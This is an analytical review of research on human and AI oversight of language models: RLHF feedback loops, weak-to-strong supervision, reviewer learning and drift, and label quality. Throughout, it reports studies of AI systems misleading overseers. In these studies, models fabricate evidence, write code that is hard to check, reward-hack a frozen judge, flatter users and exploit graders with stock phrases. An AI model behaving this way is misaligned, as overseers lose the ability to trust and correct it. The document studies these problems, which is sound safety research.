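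In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, readers who checked extracted facts against a full article caught about 74% of the errors and rejected about 9% of the correct facts. They were about eight times as likely to reject a wrong fact as a correct one, easily enough to make checking more accurate than accepting everything when 30% of the facts were wrong. If the same readers checked equally well but the source was right 95% of the time, they would be about 90% accurate, worse than the 95% they would get by accepting everything. Roughly seven in ten of their rejections would be of correct answers, compared with about two in ten in the actual experiment.

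The readers would still catch three quarters of the errors, which may justify many false alarms if an error can empty a customer's account. But their verdicts would have become much noisier as a source of rewards, even though the readers themselves had not changed.

The gain from the person and the model knowing different things also shrinks as the model improves. In the calculation for MMLU, the person adds $k(1-m)$ to the model's accuracy, or 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time. The gain is at most about 4 points when the model is right 90% of the time, and zero once the model knows everything she does. Recchia and colleagues expect this gain to fade for that reason.

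In work by Khan and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Engels and colleagues found that every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Saunders and colleagues found that better models are better critics, but also that larger models' outputs are harder to criticise. It is not yet known whether models' skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their outputs, and the answer probably differs between code that somebody can run and advice that nobody can test for years.

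## Can the trained model mislead an overseer who responds to it?

In the experiments above, people judged answers from models that were not trained on their verdicts. RLHF trains the model on the overseer's verdicts, so the answers she approves this month affect the ones she sees next month. The standard weak-to-strong experiment uses a fixed list of items, which excludes this feedback loop.

### How approval shapes the next output

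In the payment-system example, the loop would run like this:

1. The agent writes several versions of a code change.
2. The engineer rejects the versions that crash. She approves some that silently suppress an error, because her tests pass.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to write the kind of change she approved.
4. The next batch contains fewer crashes and more suppressed errors, and she approves more of it.

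The agent can mislead the overseer without intending to. Suppose it faces tasks it cannot solve, so every attempt is wrong. Two thirds of the attempts contain obvious bugs, which she approves 20% of the time, and one third contain subtle bugs, which she approves 80% of the time. Her false positive rate is 40%. Suppose also that each round of training reweights the two kinds of bug in proportion to how often she approves them. Subtle bugs then make up two thirds of the attempts after one round and eight ninths after two. Her false positive rate rises to 60% and then 73%, even though she is as good at spotting each kind of bug as before.

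A false positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses a related case, uncritical agreement with the user, and gives conditions under which bias in the preference data leads to bias in the reward and then to a change in the model's behaviour.

### What happened to paid human checkers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of that size wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem.

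As is usual in RLHF, the researchers trained the models on automatic imitations of human judgement. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on users' general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, a solution was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own. This crude rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

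People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 reading evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

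| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. In the paper's summary, false positives rise by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage points, the differences between the figures in the last row. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks. After training with the task-specific reward, their verdicts on reading questions were less accurate than chance.

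The imperfect reward seems to have caused the rise in the false positive rate. The evaluators did not put in less effort. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The questions had not become harder either, because the researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When the researchers trained the models on correct answers instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less.

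After training, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more convoluted logic, so evaluators resorted to running tests. Wrong programs then often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full test suite. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

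The programming result is less certain than the reading result. It rests on ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading experiment). The study shows that a model trained to satisfy a frozen imitation of human judgement also became better at getting real people to accept its errors. It does not show that conversation or fatigue misleads people, because the evaluators never talked to the model and judged each question only once.

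### What a higher approval rate hides

A developer usually sees how often overseers approve, not how often they are right to. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and an overseer approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 67\%$$

Now let training raise the false positive rate to 64%, about as much as in Wen's reading experiments, and leave everything else unchanged:

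$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.64} = \frac{0.40}{0.72} \approx 56\%$$

The agent is no better after training, although the overseer's approval rate has risen from 60% to 72%. The overseer's accuracy has fallen from 70% to 58%. Before training, an approval doubled the odds that an answer was right, and now it raises them by only a quarter.

The damage depends on how often the agent is right. If 90% of its answers were right, the same change would lower the share of approved answers that are right from about 95% to 92%. If only 20% were right, that share would fall from about 33% to 24%. The damage is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where the developer most needs oversight.

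### Later models and later studies

Newer experiments with people have again used small models. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given right after a conversation, with a larger language model playing the customer. Satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell, and the assistants learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers also trained assistants on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out.

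They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Immediate ratings were almost identical: 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on instant ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on later ratings. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF. Evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, and on a marketplace benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

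These shoppers relied on the assistant for facts they could not see, so the study is a better model of users than of reviewers.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For one 8-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, they took wrong answers that raters had accepted when shown the answer alone, and added the reasoning. Raters then caught 71.7% of these errors when the model had been trained only on example answers, and 60.2% after it was further trained on preferences. Across seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the more accurate ones tended to have less checkable reasoning, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

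Some of that trend probably arises because a strong model errs mainly on hard questions, where anybody would struggle to find the mistake. The raters were also language models. In a check with 19 students on competition mathematics, seeing the reasoning did not help. Their accuracy was 83.6% with the answer alone and 80.9% with the answer and reasoning. None of these studies repeats Wen's design on a frontier model, with paid checkers judging it before and after training.

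### Winning an argument and getting past a checker

The evidence that current models can change people's opinions is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a human argued for a British policy position in a text chat, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

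Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

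Persuading someone in such a chat differs from misleading a reviewer. The participants held opinions on questions without an answer key, nobody paid them to find errors, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A reviewer such as the engineer has a specific claim to test, a reason to be right and often a way to run the code. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale therefore does not show how many faulty programs she would approve.

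But the finding about false claims matters to a reviewer who checks by reading. Irons's participants needed about 46 seconds to check one fact against a full article. At that pace, checking 37 claims would take 28 minutes, twice as long as the typical conversation in Hackenburg's experiments. Such a reviewer has to choose which claims to check and accept the rest unchecked.

Language models that act as judges can be persuaded too. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on 31 cases about sales leads that involved a contradiction and a pitch from a self-interested party. The pitch misled every model on at least 87% of the cases, and explicit reasoning did not help. A different checking procedure that grounded the verdict in the evidence recovered 81% to 90% of the cases for every model. With only 31 cases the rates are imprecise, but they suggest that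 how a judge checks can matter more than how capable it is.

### Do strong students deceive frozen supervisors?

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* that strong students in the standard weak-to-strong experiment deceive their weak supervisors by behaving well where the supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where it is not. If this were right, an experiment with a frozen supervisor and fixed items could show deception after all.

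They trained students on a weak model's judgements of which response was more harmless. They trained other copies on the same labels plus a conflicting goal, either extra data that rewarded helpfulness or a direct push towards harmful choices. The conflict made the students get some items wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The *deception score* is the share of these lost items that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't:

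$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost items that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all lost items}}$$

A model counts as knowing an item if, after training on correct labels, it answers the item correctly with at least 75% confidence. In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened.

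The deception score measures where a student's mistakes fall, which is not the same as deception. A more capable student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its mistakes will fall on those items by chance. If 40% of the items a student used to get right are ones that only the strong model knows, losing items at random would give it a deception score of about 0.4.

Yang and colleagues recognise this problem. In one comparison, with GPT-2-XL as supervisor, they show that the score grew faster than the share of such items, and they conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive. This result rules out purely random losses. But the supervisor's labels are also least reliable on items it doesn't know, so the student has learned the intended behaviour least firmly there, and a conflicting goal would overturn it most easily.

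The paper acknowledges a similar confound in the experiments without a conflicting goal. Stronger students made more mistakes on items the supervisor didn't know, but the weak labels for those items may have contained more errors. The paper cannot fully separate the effect of label errors from active deception. Each result also comes from a single training run.

When the researchers trained students only on correct, confident labels, the deception scores did not fall. This is evidence against the idea that students learn where the supervisor is ignorant by seeing its mistakes. The researchers suggest that students may infer the supervisor's limits in some subtler way. A more ordinary explanation is that this filtering removes the items the supervisor is unsure about, so the student has less guidance on them.

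The supervisor never sees the student's answers, so nothing in this set-up corresponds to misleading a live judge. The student earns no extra reward for making mistakes that the supervisor would have missed. In Wen's experiments, by contrast, a wrong answer earned more reward if it looked right, and the researchers measured whether people believed it.

### Whether a person or a frozen model is easier to exploit

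A frozen model is not necessarily a safer overseer than a human, because a student that writes its own answers can exploit a frozen grader too. An experiment at Google DeepMind shows this happening.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The judge, a frozen smaller model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), read each solution and decided whether to approve it, and its verdicts were the only measure of correctness in training. The trained model's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. A developer without the correct answers would not have known when to stop training. The same pattern developed faster with an even weaker judge.

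Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers, and mostly stayed there as training continued. In early runs, however, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length, and its criticisms grew until it won on almost every problem. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also removed some useful detail.

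Frozen judges can have weaknesses that no person shares. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases were enough to make Llama-3-70B approve wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. An engineer would not approve a single symbol as a program, so in this respect an experiment that trains a student against a frozen judge may overstate how easily people are misled.

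People can also notice that something is wrong, discuss it and change the rules. Suppose the engineer's colleague finds a failed refund in the production system and traces it to a suppressed error. The team then requires every caught error to be logged, and an automatic check enforces this. After that, the agent gets no reward for hiding errors this way.

How well a model can mislead its overseers depends on whether anyone notices. Wen's evaluators got no warning, and most of them did not notice. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues point out that the same outputs may also fool developers who spot-check them. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better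 than guessing on Wen's models.

Discussing their judgments helps evaluators only when they make different mistakes. The review of automatic graders describes nine frontier models whose errors were so similar that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent ones. People may differ more, but evaluators who all rely on a few simple tests will tend to miss the same bugs.

Some rule changes can limit manipulation without anyone having to detect it. A developer can cap the length of explanations, since volume gave the AI its advantage in Hackenburg's chats and the critic its advantage over Kenton's judge. Better still, overseers can wait for the outcome before they rate the work, as Liang's simulated customers did. An assistant can make a customer expect an 8K television, but the customer gives the rating after seeing which television arrives. For code, overseers would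 rate the refund system after it has processed real refunds, which is slow and, for some errors, too late.

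## Overseers who learn or drift while they work

When the engineer's team traced a failed refund to a suppressed error and changed its rules, it also changed how it judged code. In the earlier notation, $h_t$ became $h_{t+1}$. An overseer's rule can change in four ways. She can learn the task, such as how the refund code works, learn which mistakes a particular model tends to make, or revise her idea of a good output. She can also get worse because she is tired, because approving has become a habit, or because she no longer does the kind of work she checks. A frozen supervisor reproduces none of these changes.

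### Learning the task takes feedback

Practice improves judgement mainly when people find out which of their earlier judgements were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants picked the human passage and rated their confidence. One group saw the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only its overall results at the end.

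The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair, enough to more than double over a session. Without feedback, accuracy did not improve.

Feedback seems to have weakened a false belief, apparently held by many participants, that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. The odds of a right answer were about eight times higher without feedback, and about three times higher with it, when the easier passage really was the human one. The groups were equally confident on average, but people without feedback did worse than guessing on the answers they were most certain about.

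Spotting AI authorship is a different task from oversight, and people do not always learn from feedback. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues saw the correct answer after every question and barely improved, probably because one exam question rarely helps with the next, whereas GPT-4o's style recurs in every passage. The clearest case of learning in oversight itself comes from the study by Jain and colleagues, where raters got better at checking Gemini's sentences with practice, perhaps because they could use evidence from the web to correct their mistakes as they worked.

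The engineer gets feedback only when a mistake comes to light. Suppose she approves 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and 4 of the faults cause a visible failure within a year. Judging by her record, she is wrong 4% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. She will learn to spot faults like those four, but the lack of other failures will make her more confident in her other approvals, even if she gets no better at catching the faults that stay hidden.

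If nobody can check the work, overseers lose even this partial feedback. Developers can create some feedback by planting known errors among the outputs, much as Irons and colleagues did to test their readers. But people can plant only errors they understand, so an overseer trained this way gets no practice on faults beyond her understanding.

### Learning a model's habits

An overseer can also learn about the model while the task stays just as hard. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people at New York University judged which of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story was right, without having read the story. In the consultancy sessions, an adviser who had the story, either a person or GPT-4, argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. The group met regularly to review cases the judges had gotten wrong, so the judges had feedback.

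In these meetings they collected signs that GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer, such as quoting little from the story or using quotations unrelated to its argument. Its replies also often revealed that its answer was wrong when a judge asked about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story.

Judges were right in 87% of the sessions in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when human advisers did. This is evidence about oversight, but it comes from only 76 sessions with GPT-4. The researchers also did not track accuracy over time, so it is unclear whether the meetings helped or GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers from the start.

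The judges' suspicion also led them to reject 26% of the correct answers GPT-4 argued for, compared with 87% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.3. By the condition derived earlier, such a judge does better than someone who accepts everything only if the model is right less than about 77% of the time.

Knowledge of a model's habits can also go out of date. The paper suggests that GPT-4 was bad at lying partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. A new version might lie better, and training on the judges' verdicts could remove the signs they look for. A judge who still relied on those signs would then trust wrong answers that lacked them.

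### Standards that follow the outputs

People often discover what they want from a model by looking at what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners who had built products on language models graded GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out up to three well-known names or things from each of 100 tweets. Software then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The paper calls this *criteria drift*.

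Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to accept those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. A small change like this can greatly affect the approval rate. Suppose every output has three entries, and each is a proper noun 80% of the time, independently of the others. The two rules then approve

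$$\text{all three: } 0.8^3 \approx 51\% \qquad \text{at least two: } 0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) \approx 90\%$$

The approval rate rises by 39 points although the model has not changed.

Some of this revision is sensible. According to the paper, people need criteria to grade but can't find their criteria without grading. The engineer started looking for suppressed errors only after she had seen several. A frozen supervisor cannot discover a new criterion this way.

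But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how far such changes are genuine and how far people are adapting to the particular outputs they review. In that study, some concerns raised by experts and lay users became less common after they reviewed outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention. If every change an agent writes contains a few minor errors, the engineer may come to see them as normal, and her standard will then depend partly on the model she is judging.

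Both studies concern people who evaluate AI output, but neither had an answer key, so neither can show whether the revised criteria were better. Consistency isn't a good guide either, since one practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, only to match their earlier grades. A developer could put old outputs back in the queue to check whether an overseer's standard has changed, but would still have to decide whether the new one is better.

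### Habit and lost skill

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it published the figure in an announcement that argues for less manual approval. The approval rate alone is not enough to show that users are careless. If 3% of the requests were risky, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who refused 3% at random and let nearly all the risky ones through.

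*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier, found that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step more often than new users do. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have learned when to step in, but they may also be setting harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions each group missed.

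Fatigue is harder to detect in these data. Milička and colleagues found no significant decline in the group without feedback, but a session of 17 pairs is much shorter than a working day of code review.

Studies of skill loss mostly measure how well people do a job without AI after they have used it, not how well they judge the AI's work. They matter to oversight only if reviewing depends on the same skills, as it probably does for an engineer who checks refund code. The best-known medical example is software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that found a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before and while they used such software,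 and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Growths found in, before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% of procedures | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies counted different kinds of growth, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The Polish study compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, and a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The Norwegian trial found no significant change between the first phase and the last for either group. For its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range,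 so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large, although they come from only six doctors.

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while the software was on, but they did not clearly keep the gain. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase, their odds of finding a growth were almost back to their starting level (odds ratio 1.03). Months of seeing the AI's marks had not harmed their skill, and the trial did not detect any lasting improvement.

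Programming studies give more reason for concern, at least for people who are still learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with AI and 26 without it. The AI group finished one task in about half the time (5.9 minutes versus 11.4). Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. At the later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. An engineer who does not remember the code she approved will have trouble noticing when the next change conflicts with it.

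How people use AI seems to affect how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, while Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations, and people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a related pattern among 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs that AI had replaced practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to elite contest teams.

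Testing an overseer with her assistant can overstate what she could do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, well below their apparent ability with help. People who had not asked for help solved 3.86 a minute.

### Improving labellers in model experiments

Weak-to-strong researchers have built two set-ups in which the source of the labels improves. One is bootstrapping, the chain of successively larger labellers described earlier. For chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the smallest supervisor and the final student. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as students got larger, whereas under direct supervision it stopped rising, because several small gaps between supervisor and student are easier to cross in chess than one large one. On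 the language tasks and in reward modelling, the share of the performance gap recovered did not fall as supervisor and student grew further apart, which may be why the chain helped little there.

The human equivalent would be to have a junior reviewer train a more able one, who then takes over.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, came closer to learning from mistakes:

1. A small model trains on easy questions with known answers.
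2. The researchers find the parts of the answers it got wrong and give them more weight.
3. A new copy of the small model trains on the reweighted data. This repeats for up to five rounds and stops early if a new copy makes at least as many weighted errors as the model did before training.
4. The copies vote on the answers to new questions, with more accurate copies counting for more. The strong student trains on these answers together with the original labelled questions.

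The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the last two rows, the small models were trained on easy questions and all the models were tested on hard ones.

| Questions | One small model | Small models voting | Student of one | Student of the vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
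| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The second step works only because the researchers have the right answers, so these models depend on feedback, as Milička's participants did. The gain partly carried over to harder questions, but on Quartz the small models' improvement shrank from about four points to one. A person who learned to review on code she could check might likewise find that her training helped less when she moved on to code she couldn't check.

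In the *EnsemW2S* algorithm, the weak models are finished before they label any questions for the student, although the paper describes its method as refining them while the strong model trains. Supervisors in *EnsemW2S* and bootstrapping do not learn from watching their students, so they cannot pick up a student's habits, adjust their standards to its answers, or grow careless after a long run of good ones.

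A closer experiment would have the weak model judge a batch of the student's own answers, fine-tune the weak model on the correct labels for some share of them, and repeat with the newly trained student. That share would represent how often overseers find out whether they were right, and at zero the weak model would stay frozen. This experiment could test learning, but habit and fatigue would still have to be studied in people.

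### Which way the bias runs

Experiments with a frozen supervisor underestimate human oversight where people find out whether their verdicts were right, as they do when code fails in production. The size of the gain from this feedback is uncertain: it was almost ten points after one short session of spotting AI-written text, and close to nothing on the exam questions.

Without such feedback, human overseers may start to approve work routinely, let their standards drift towards whatever the model produces, and lose skill. A frozen supervisor cannot represent this decline. Nobody has a good estimate of it, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills fade at all. But weak-to-strong experiments are meant to model work that people cannot check, where feedback is scarcest. For that work, a frozen supervisor is more likely to overstate how well human overseers perform than to understate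 it.

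## From better labels to a better-trained model

An overseer's labels change when she learns, tires or asks for help. Users see only the model trained on those labels, so the change matters to them only if it affects the trained model. Label accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it will.

### Which mistakes the student keeps

The students that Burns and colleagues trained averaged out their supervisor's random mistakes but copied its predictable ones. Their gain over the supervisor almost disappeared when each prompt included the supervisor's label.

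When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling this could happen before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but a developer needs the correct answers to find that peak. The student began copying much sooner when the mistakes were on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn. When the mistakes were random, accuracy often kept improving.

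Collecting more labels therefore helps the student average out scattered errors, but gives it more practice at errors that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. When they blurred the pattern by adding random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the labels less closely but were no better at the task.

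A simple model shows when help for the overseer would backfire. Suppose she mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of the items, and the student repeats a share $\kappa$ of her mistakes and makes no others. Its error rate is then $\kappa\varepsilon$. If help lowers her error rate from $\varepsilon_0$ to $\varepsilon_1$ but raises the copied share from $\kappa_0$ to $\kappa_1$, the student improves only if

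$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_0} < \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1}$$

In the earlier example of the hurried reviewer, the assistant cut her mistakes from 25 to 15 in a hundred, a factor of 1.7. But the share of her mistakes that the student copied rose from 40% to 100%, a factor of 2.5, so the student got worse.

Experiments with people give some reason to expect the copied share to rise. Readers who saw only an AI's explanations accepted about 60% of its wrong answers, so many of their mistakes repeated the AI's. A student that shares training data or a base model with the assistant might predict those mistakes easily. This inference combines two separate sets of results, and it would not hold if the assistant mostly supplied evidence that people could check, or if its errors had little in common with the student's.

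### Splitting the supervisor's error in two

Li and Cai put the effect of error structure into an exact formula for linear students, which inherit only the errors they can express. In the main case they analyse, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}} \qquad\qquad \text{student} = A + E_{\text{in}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error the student can express, $E_{\text{out}}$ is the error it cannot, and $A$ is the error it would have even with correct labels. In the two worlds mentioned earlier, where the supervisors are equally good and the students are not, $A$ is 2:

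| | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{out}}$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly filtered | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Errors mostly copied | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The student beats its supervisor only if $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $A$. This fits an older theoretical result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor.

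The formula also shows how a large improvement in the overseer could make the student worse. If tools remove all 4 units of $E_{\text{out}}$ from the supervisor in the first row, but an assistant's bad habit adds 1 unit of $E_{\text{in}}$, the supervisor's error falls from 5 to 2 and the student's rises from 3 to 4.

These results assume squared error and one linear learning rule shared by every supervisor. These assumptions cover training a final layer on top of a frozen model, but not ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the patterns a model can express. The experiments are all simulations. In one, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

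Some evidence from real models also suggests this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge, meaning what each model knows that the other doesn't, explains how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, measured how similar the two models in each pair were before training, and tested whether this similarity predicted the student's gain on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that complementary knowledge matters beyond the supervisor's accuracy. If so, an assistant that makes an overseer's judgements more like the student's may raise her accuracy while removing part of what she could have taught the student.

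A developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether training on them helped. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the same supervisors give the same answers and produce identical students, and only the correct answers differ. In one world, the student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 unit larger than that supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 units smaller. Any procedure that judges whether training helped without using correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of these worlds. Similarly, a human overseer's labels may change after she gets an assistant, but without some correct answers nobody can tell whether the change will improve the student.

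### What happened when researchers upgraded the supervisor

The most direct test is to improve a supervisor's labels, train one student on the old labels and another on the new ones, and compare the students. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* ran several versions of this test on yes/no science questions. The first two rows below use the 1.8-billion-parameter labeller described earlier, with the larger model as its helper and a copy of the larger model as the student. In the other rows, GPT-2 models supervised GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

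| Change to the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model supplies background knowledge | 67.6% → 74.9% | 82.6% → 84.8% |
| Two copies of the larger model debate for three rounds | 67.6% → 66.7% | 82.6% → 82.2% |
| 17 small models vote | 66.1% → 68.9% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| 7 medium models vote | 69.4% → 71.4% | 73.0% → 73.8% |
| 13 layers of one medium model vote | 69.4% → 71.9% | 73.0% → 73.1% |
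| Small models trained in sequence to correct one another | 68.5% → 69.5% | 68.5% → 67.9% |

Only background knowledge clearly improved both the supervisor and the student. The supervisor gained 7.3 points and the student gained 2.2, about 30% as much. Debate slightly worsened both the labels and the student trained on them. Having the 13 layers vote gave better labels than having seven separate models vote, but a slightly worse student. The researchers suggest this is because the seven models differed from one another more than the layers did.

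Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The GPT-2 experiments used a test set of 2,000 items, so a gap of about a point could easily be due to chance. The small GPT-2 supervisor also scored 66.1% before the voting experiment and 68.5% before the sequential one, although the researchers say they used the same set-up. That 2.4-point difference is larger than most of the gains in the table.

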